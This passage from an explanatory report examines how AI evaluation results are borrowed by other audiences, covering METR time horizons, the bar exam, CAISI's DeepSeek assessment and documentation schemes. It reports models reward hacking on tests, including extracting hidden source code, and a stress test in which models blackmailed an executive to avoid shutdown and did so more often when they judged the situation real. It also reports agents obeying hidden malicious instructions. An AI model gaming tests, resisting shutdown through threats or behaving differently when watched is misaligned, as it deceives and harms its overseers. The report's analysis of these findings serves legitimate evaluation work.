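Forecasters use the trend more carefully when they state their other assumptions, because readers can then dispute them. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the horizon in a model to predict when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. One forecaster's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the estimated doubling time became shorter. But METR's author notes that one of the model's published parameters, for which there is little data, can move the date anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

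Evidence from workplaces suggests extrapolations can be far off. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared them with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, a forecaster relying on the extrapolation would expect a given ability at work about 20 months too early. Some of the gap may come from differences in how METR and the companies define and time a task.

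METR has tried to cover more of what these readers want to know. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements. The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. In one task, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were still improving exponentially at some tasks that a computer can check.

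### When the model exploits the test

The horizon also depends on what counts as a success. OpenAI acknowledges that removing the successes GPT-5.4 gained by reward hacking cut its estimate from about 13 hours to about 6. The Federal Reserve's table lists the corrected figure, 5.7 hours. Anyone who used the uncorrected figure would have overstated the horizon by more than a factor of two.

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and calculated its time horizon in three ways, but the correction was too large for METR to settle on any figure (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

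| How METR treated cheating | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Counting cheating as failure suits a customer who wants the work done properly, but it may understate ability, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend. A reader who borrowed only the 11.3-hour figure would miss that evidence.

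METR also told the public not to rely on the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, although METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions. A company that advertised such a test as clearance to release a model would be making a claim its evaluator had expressly rejected.

### A stress test read as ordinary behaviour

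In 2025 Anthropic tested whether models would harm the company using them if that kept them from being replaced. In the best-known scenario, a model managed email at a fictional company. It learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Anthropic had deliberately left the model few ways to protect itself other than blackmail. *Agentic Misalignment*, published that June, reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose blackmail in 96% of attempts.

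Anthropic claimed that models from several companies could behave this way under pressure. It said it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use, and acknowledged that the scenarios were artificial and forced models to choose between failing and doing harm.

Press coverage had begun a month earlier, when Anthropic described a similar test in the system card for Opus 4. The BBC's headline was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". In the article, the BBC explained that the company was fictional and that the model could choose only between blackmail and accepting its replacement. Someone who saw only the headline would reasonably have thought that any user could provoke blackmail by threatening to switch to a different chatbot. Fortune's headline in June was more precise, because it included both the 96% figure and the condition that a model's goals or existence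 were under threat, but it left out how carefully Anthropic had arranged the threat.

The 96% is the share of cases in which a model misbehaves once the situation has arisen. To get the rate in ordinary use, a reader would also need to know how often the situation arises, which the experiment didn't measure. If it arose once in ten million conversations, a billion conversations would include 100 such situations and 96 cases of blackmail.

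For an individual, this risk is very small. Someone who has 1,000 conversations a year would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting the behaviour in that year. But a service that handled a billion conversations a week would produce about 5,000 cases a year. The same experiment could therefore justify questions from a regulator without giving most users a reason to stop using the product.

The 96% may not carry over to real situations either, even identical ones. In a further experiment, Anthropic asked Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of cases where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of cases where it said it was being tested. This suggests that tests may understate the behaviour when a model recognises them. But the cases were grouped by what the model said it believed, so other differences between the groups could explain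 part of the gap.

The clearest harm from the coverage would be misplaced fear, which no one has a good measure of. The coverage may also have done some good by making companies more cautious about giving agents access to private email.

### An exam score read as professional skill

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated version of the bar exam, the test that most American law graduates must pass before they can practise. OpenAI put this passing score around the top 10% of test takers.

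The legal software company Casetext promoted its new assistant, CoCounsel, by pointing out that the model behind it had passed the bar exam. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, by Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues, including two people from Casetext, cautiously presented the result as a sign that such models could support the delivery of legal services. But a lawyer reading an advertisement could easily take the score as evidence that the product would do competent legal work.

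In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez examined the claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. A percentile depends on who else took the test, and this one appeared to be based on February sittings in Illinois. Many people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, so they score lower on average. Martínez compared the same GPT-4 score with the scores of other groups.

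| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February test takers | About 90th percentile | Not estimated |
| July test takers | About 68th | About 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. For someone choosing a legal assistant, the last row is the most relevant, because the alternative is usually a qualified lawyer. GPT-4 did worst on the essays, which are also closer to legal work than the multiple-choice questions are. Martínez estimated some of these figures from incomplete published data, so the exact percentiles are uncertain.

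Even with a corrected percentile, the exam would not be a test of legal practice. A human candidate who passes has usually also spent three years in law school and will normally learn the work under experienced lawyers. Examiners can leave out skills they expect people to acquire elsewhere. A model may pass without those skills, so the same score supports fewer conclusions about the model than about a graduate.

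On 1 March 2023, a New York lawyer submitted a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and a judge later imposed a $5,000 fine. GPT-4's bar exam percentile was not to blame, since OpenAI announced it two weeks after the filing. But the incident shows what the exam could miss, because bar candidates never have to check whether a cited case exists.

### A government assessment read as a buyer's guide

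In September 2025, the US government's CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with several American models on 19 benchmarks and found the DeepSeek models less capable, especially in software engineering and cybersecurity. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were given. When evaluators used a common technique to bypass safeguards, that same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

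CAISI chose these questions because the White House, in its AI Action Plan that July, had told it to study Chinese models, including whether their answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also drew a conclusion for buyers when he announced the results, saying the findings showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

Whether that is good advice depends on what the buyer plans to do. Hidden instructions are a serious danger for an agent that reads email from strangers, but much less of one for a hospital tool that reads only the hospital's own records. A company offering a chatbot to teenagers should care a great deal about the 94%, while one whose only users are trained staff may not care much. Political bias matters in a tool that summarises the news, but hardly at all in one that calculates doses.

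CAISI also found that an American model, GPT-5 mini, matched DeepSeek's best model at 35% lower cost on average. That is closer to what a buyer wants to know, but a company running DeepSeek's freely available weights on its own computers would have different costs.

Critics such as Eric Hartford, who develops open models, objected that the report made a model that anyone can inspect and modify sound like a security threat, even though it found no hidden malicious code in the weights. They have a point about the announcement's language, but a model can be easy to hijack without containing malicious code. Being able to modify the weights also helps only buyers who have the skill to fix the problem.

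The evaluation could also make buyers less cautious than they should be. CAISI ran the models on its own servers rather than DeepSeek's, so buyers can learn little from its results about what happens to data that people enter into DeepSeek's app. A buyer of the app would need to check that separately, even if the model had done well on every test.

### When borrowing is legitimate

Borrowing a result is often sensible, because a new test can cost far more than the decision is worth. The borrower can write out the steps from the score to the new decision, as Kane advised, and then has to gather new evidence only for the steps that the original evaluators didn't need.

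Borrowing another audience's results sometimes causes no problems. The blackmail experiment showed that a model could choose to threaten someone. That is enough reason for a regulator to ask a developer what its agents can do with private email, even without an estimate of how often blackmail occurs. Anyone borrowing an uncertain figure can also check whether the uncertainty affects their decision. If a company would make the same choice whether Opus 4.5's time horizon was two hours or 20, the wide range around METR's estimate doesn't matter.

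When a step is missing, the borrower can sometimes fill it with existing data. Martínez did this for the bar exam by changing the comparison group, without asking GPT-4 any new questions. For a stress test, the developer could search its records to see how often the situation arises. Suppose it searched a random ten million conversations and found no case of an agent discovering both a threat to itself and a secret it could use. The true rate could still be as high as about three in ten million. If agents resorted to blackmail in 96% of those cases, there could be up to roughly 290 cases of blackmail per billion conversations. The search would greatly narrow the range of possible rates, but might not satisfy a regulator.

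A customer can check whether a borrowed score holds locally with a few dozen of its own tasks. Suppose a law firm reads that a model completes 90% of legal research tasks correctly. The firm tests the model on 30 tasks chosen at random from its own files, and decides in advance to reject the figure if the model fails eight or more. If the model's true success rate at the firm is 90%, the chance of that many failures is less than 1%, but if the true rate is 60%, the chance is about 96%. Thirty tasks are too few to tell 90% from 85% or to find rare but serious failures, but they can reveal a large drop before the firm signs a contract.

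Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that led its general index of AI capabilities. The index could still rank the models correctly by capability, but a high rank didn't mean a model was ready to do the work of Epoch's staff. A hospital shouldn't rely on Epoch's result either, but it could test models on its own tasks in the same way.

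If a decision depends on how much faster people will work, measuring their speed can be easier than inferring it from a model's score. METR's author explains that converting a horizon into a speed-up requires detailed records of the time people spend prompting, waiting and checking. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a simpler approach. Researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight working hours to make a program run faster. The people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

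This was a pilot with a single task, and it compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people worked with either model than without AI. But a company deciding whether to pay for a newer model could run a similar trial on one of its own tasks. With ten employees, it would take 80 hours of their time, and the result would describe the company's own staff and work.

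## Can one evaluation serve several audiences?

People who use a result produced for someone else often have to make up for what the original evaluators left out. Evaluators could reduce this work by planning for several audiences from the start, but experts disagree about how far this is possible. Some want shared standard tests, while others want a separate test for each kind of decision.

### The case for shared tests

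Scores are hard to compare when every organisation runs a test in its own way. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. In 181 cases, more than one organisation reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. Some of the differences may not be real, because the software that matched benchmark names was right only 77.4% of the time in a check. But a reader who compared one company's best figure with another's worst could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

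A shared test with fixed questions, settings and scoring would remove many of these differences and spread the cost of building a good test over everyone who used it. The strongest argument for a shared test may be that it would make companies more accountable. A company that chooses its own test can choose one it expects to pass, and it can blame an outsider's test for a bad result. It has fewer excuses if it agreed to the same test as its competitors before anyone saw the scores.

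Governments have begun to build such tests. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a programme in which developers can volunteer their models for testing on unseen data, with common measures and scoring. The programme will start with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) argues that agreement between countries on methods should also make results easier to compare.

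### The case for separate tests

A score shared across audiences can hide what a particular decision depends on. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of software that screens job applicants. One business may want to avoid missing strong candidates, while another wants to filter out weak ones.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are strong. At one setting, the software selects 300 people, including 90 of the strong applicants. At another, it selects 60 people, including 50 of the strong applicants. An employer struggling to fill jobs would prefer the first setting, because it misses only ten strong applicants. An employer with too many applications would prefer the second, because five out of six people it selects are strong. F1, a standard score that combines the share of strong applicants selected with the share of selected applicants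 who are strong, is 0.45 for the first setting and 0.63 for the second, so a ranking by F1 would mislead the first employer.

Both employers could still use the same test data and summarise it differently. Separate tests are easier to justify when the tasks have to differ. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* recommends fitting a test to the system's purpose, setting and users. A standard test of dose calculation, for example, won't contain a particular hospital's incomplete notes. Shared tests also tend to need automatic scoring, because so many people run them. The International Network warns that this pushes evaluators towards testing abilities that a computer can score easily, which may not be the ones they care about.

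NIST supports both approaches. Weeks after launching its shared programme, it published a draft method for organisations that want to build their own evaluations instead of relying on what ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) calls "one-size-fits-all tests". The shared programme would be more useful to a developer comparing its model with others, and the draft method would be more useful to a hospital choosing a product.

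### One cyber test reported four ways

One compromise is to use the same test data for every audience but write each a separate report, with its own claim and threshold. Suppose an outside evaluator builds 100 small simulated company networks and asks AI agents to break into them. Under each set of conditions, each agent attacks every network ten times, for a total of 1,000 attempts.

| What the evaluator tested | Spending per attempt | Successful attempts |
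|---|---|---|
| New model, safeguards removed | $20 | 30% |
| Previous model, safeguards removed | $20 | 22% |
| New model, safeguards removed | $200 | 45% |
| New model as sold, with safeguards | $20 | 3% |

The customer here is a security firm that breaks into clients' networks, with their permission, to find weaknesses. The developer has approved the firm to use the version without safeguards.

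| Audience | Claim | What its report must add | What it should leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The new model is better at these tasks than the previous one | Results for each network, and transcripts of failures | Networks that the evaluator is saving for later tests |
| Regulator | A well-funded attacker could do serious damage with this model | The legal threshold, the margin of error, and a determined attempt to get past the safeguards | The comparison with the previous model, unless the law refers to it |
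| Customer | The model finds weaknesses at an acceptable price | Costs, false reports of weaknesses, and any damage to the networks | Results for the version with safeguards, which the firm won't use |
| Public | The product on sale rarely helps people who make simple requests to break into a network | What the networks were like, who paid for the test, and the risk if safeguards fail | Attack methods and full transcripts |

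For the developer, the main result is the rise from 22% to 30%. If the new model did better on 31 networks and worse on nine, the improvement is unlikely to be chance. The nine where it did worse could be the most useful part of the report, because engineers can check them for regressions.

Suppose the law restricts any model that, without safeguards, succeeds in more than 40% of such attacks. The 45% result is above that threshold, but it is less certain than 1,000 attempts would suggest, because attempts on the same network tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the 1,000 attempts are only as informative as 100 independent ones, and the margin of error is about ten points either way. The regulator could demand a larger test or perhaps impose a temporary restriction, but it couldn't yet prove a breach.

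The security firm would probably choose the cheaper attempts. At $20 per attempt and a 30% success rate, a successful break-in costs about $67, compared with about $444 at $200 per attempt and a 45% success rate. The firm also needs to know how often the model reports a weakness that doesn't exist, because its staff would have to check every report. It can't calculate this false-alarm rate from the success rates.

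The public report could lead with the 3% rate with safeguards, but omitting the much higher rates without them would be misleading, because safeguards can fail. The report can leave out the details of an attack, but it must include any result that would change a reader's mind. A single report for everyone would risk mixing up different kinds of performance, which Keller and colleagues warn about.

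Sharing the networks could save a lot of money. If building them costs $500,000 and running all the attempts costs $260,000, the shared project costs $760,000. If four audiences each built their own networks, they would spend $2.26 million in total to run the same attempts. However, $200,000 of the running cost comes from the expensive attempts, which mainly serve the regulator, so the audiences would have to agree on who pays for them.

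The evaluator also has to plan all four reports before testing begins. If it had tested only the product as sold, it could not have obtained the regulator's result by rewriting the report. OpenAI's playbook matches each claim to a harness for the same reason. A scoring mistake would also affect all four reports, whereas four separate tests might have exposed it. The company could also advertise the 3% and ignore the rest, so each report should list the claims made in the other three.

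Even then, the security firm might need its own test. If most of its clients are hospitals with old equipment, results from 100 simulated offices may be a poor guide to its work.

### Three ways to document a test

Researchers have proposed several standard forms for recording what a test is for. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for reporting on formal evaluations of AI systems. The Eval Factsheets by Bordes and colleagues use 27 questions to describe an evaluation method. Evaluation Cards present information about benchmarks and models on a website, together with published scores.

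| | Audit Cards | Eval Factsheets | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields for purpose | The goal, the risks under study, and the expected users and setting | One or more of four purposes: development, selection, deployment or research | The goal, the intended audience and the tasks |
| Fields for permitted use | What the test excluded, how to interpret scores, and what would make the result out of date | "Not suitable for" notes under known limitations | A separate field for uses outside the benchmark's scope |
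| How the creators developed it | Reviews of 25 papers, 20 evaluation reports and 21 governance frameworks, plus ten interviews | Analysis of hundreds of evaluations, plus three worked examples | A review of 52 papers, plus interviews (the paper gives both 10 and 12 as the number) |
| Evidence of adoption | None reported | None reported | A working website covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks |

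Audit Cards include the most questions about how long a result stays valid and who will receive which parts of it. These questions matter because reports rarely include the answers. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports, and none gave the conditions that would make its results out of date.

Eval Factsheets gives the plainest warnings. Its example for HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, says the benchmark is unsuitable for judging the quality of production code because it has no tests for style, documentation or security. A company choosing a coding tool could use that warning immediately. But the ImageNet example lists "research" and "model selection" together without explaining what evidence supports each purpose, even though Eval Factsheets says that different purposes often need conflicting designs.

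Evaluation Cards come closest to the middle course because they present the same records in two ways. The research view lists missing settings by name, such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The summary view, meant mainly for officials and other non-technical readers, states in plain language that nobody documented how the model was prompted. It also has short notes on what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and who it is for. But customers and the public have no view of their own, and the site offers no assessment of whether a score is good enough for a particular use. A hospital or regulator would still have to make that argument, for example in a validity case.

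The size of the website is weak evidence of adoption, because software fills in most of the cards from existing sources. The fields for purpose and excluded uses come from benchmark descriptions that a language model writes from published material, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. The software checks these descriptions for accuracy but not for completeness, so a description could pass while omitting the most important excluded use. The field for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained relies on developers to volunteer the information, and in June 2026 it was empty for every benchmark. Reuel and colleagues were still working on integration with Hugging Face, which could bring in many more users.

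The three schemes are not entirely independent, because Anka Reuel worked on both Audit Cards and Evaluation Cards. The Evaluation Cards paper compares 16 schemes and tools on six features chosen by the team that built the cards, and only Evaluation Cards get full marks on all six.

### Does documentation change what readers do?

A warning about misuse helps only if people read it and act on it. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers have little time for evaluation reports and often read them only at a high level. Some interviewees liked Evaluation Cards, and one said the time saved was "huge". But the researchers recruited the interviewees through their own contacts and were still planning a systematic study of how well people could use the cards.

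*What's documented in AI?* (2024) comes closest to an experiment. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote detailed model cards (documents that describe a model and its uses) for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Their average weekly downloads rose by 29%, with a plausible range of about 11% to 48%. Downloads of 92 similar models without new cards did not change significantly.

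This suggests that documentation can influence people, but more downloads aren't necessarily good. A clear card might attract people who would use the model well, or it might only make the model look more trustworthy. The study didn't measure whether anyone understood the card or avoided an unsuitable use.

*Interactive Model Cards* (2022) reports interviews in which analysts without formal training in machine learning compared an interactive card with an ordinary one. Interviews like these can show which card people prefer, but not whether they make better decisions with it. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) studied the people who write the documents. Participants who used a tool called DocML covered a wider range of topics, while only one person in the group without it changed the section on intended use.

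No study has yet shown that any of the three schemes leads readers to use evaluation results more appropriately. A fairly cheap experiment could test this. Researchers could give about 190 purchasing staff the same test result, add a "not suitable for" warning to half the copies, and count how many people in each group relied on the result for the wrong purpose. If the warning reduced misuse from 50% to 30%, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

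### Open questions and secret ones

Even with better forms, evaluators still have to decide how much of a test to publish. Publishing the questions lets outsiders find mistakes like those in Humanity's Last Exam, but it also makes the questions more likely to end up in models' training data.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends keeping some questions secret. Evaluators can then compare a model's scores on the public and secret questions. Suppose an evaluator randomly divides 200 questions into 150 public and 50 secret ones, and a model scores 90% on the public questions and 76% on the secret ones. The margin of error on the 14-point gap is about 13 points, so a likely explanation is that the model saw some of the public questions in training. With only 20 secret questions, the margin would be about 19 points, and the same gap could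 easily be chance.

The institute thinks evaluators need to withhold a large share of the questions to reduce contamination substantially, because developers can use the public ones to generate similar training material. It considers independent organisations and government institutes suitable for holding the withheld questions.

A mistake in a secret answer key could go unnoticed for years. One remedy is audited access, in which a second organisation examines the questions, answers and scoring under a confidentiality agreement and publishes the error rate it finds. It could also check that no developer has seen the questions. The public would still have to trust the auditor, but would no longer have to rely only on the organisation that wrote the test.

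### Who should see the details?

Details that help an expert judge a test may also help an attacker. ISED recommends openness by default, with three levels of disclosure. The last column below applies these levels to the cyber test.

| Who receives the information | What they should receive | Example from the cyber test |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Enough to understand the result, without details that make misuse easier | Success rates, margins of error, a general description of the networks, and an invented example |
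| Trusted organisations, such as governments and oversight bodies | More sensitive material, under suitable controls | The networks, the scoring software and selected transcripts |
| The developer | Detailed findings, including weaknesses it needs to fix | Requests that got past the safeguards |

At every level, ISED wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. This arrangement is sensible, but it works only if the middle level includes someone who is willing and able to challenge the result. It also adds security risks. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that detailed information about a company's own tests helps outside evaluators interpret their findings but gives the company more to protect.

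Tiered disclosure can also become an excuse for telling the public nothing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one developer that says it aims to inform governments about certain serious risks but decides for itself what to include. The developer does not commit to publishing its evaluation reports when it deploys a model. Charnock and colleagues note that a promise of complete secrecy may make companies more willing to accept outside assessments, but it leaves the public unable to hold them to account. They describe a compromise in which a developer can block publication of the findings but must still disclose the assessment's purpose and dates, so that readers at least know a result is missing.

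Delaying publication is another option. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that companies could tell auditors and regulators which family an internal model belongs to shortly before telling the public. This works well for business plans that soon stop being sensitive, but less well for a working attack, which stays dangerous until someone fixes the weakness.

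### When a pass mark becomes a target

A regulator needs a clear threshold so that companies know what the law requires, but Goodhart's law applies to any pass mark it publishes. ISED warns that overly rigid standards could encourage gaming. Reuel and colleagues decided not to give grades or pass marks for a similar reason. They worry that companies will present a well-completed card as proof of a good evaluation. Their completeness score is the average across 28 fields, so a benchmark's creators could raise it from 50% to 100% by filling in every missing field without improving the test.

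A regulator can't avoid thresholds so easily, but it could publish the pass mark and still draw new secret tasks for each test. Some draws would be harder than others, so two companies could get different scores by chance. The regulator could correct for this by including some of the same secret tasks in every test, but each reuse would give companies another opportunity to discover those tasks.
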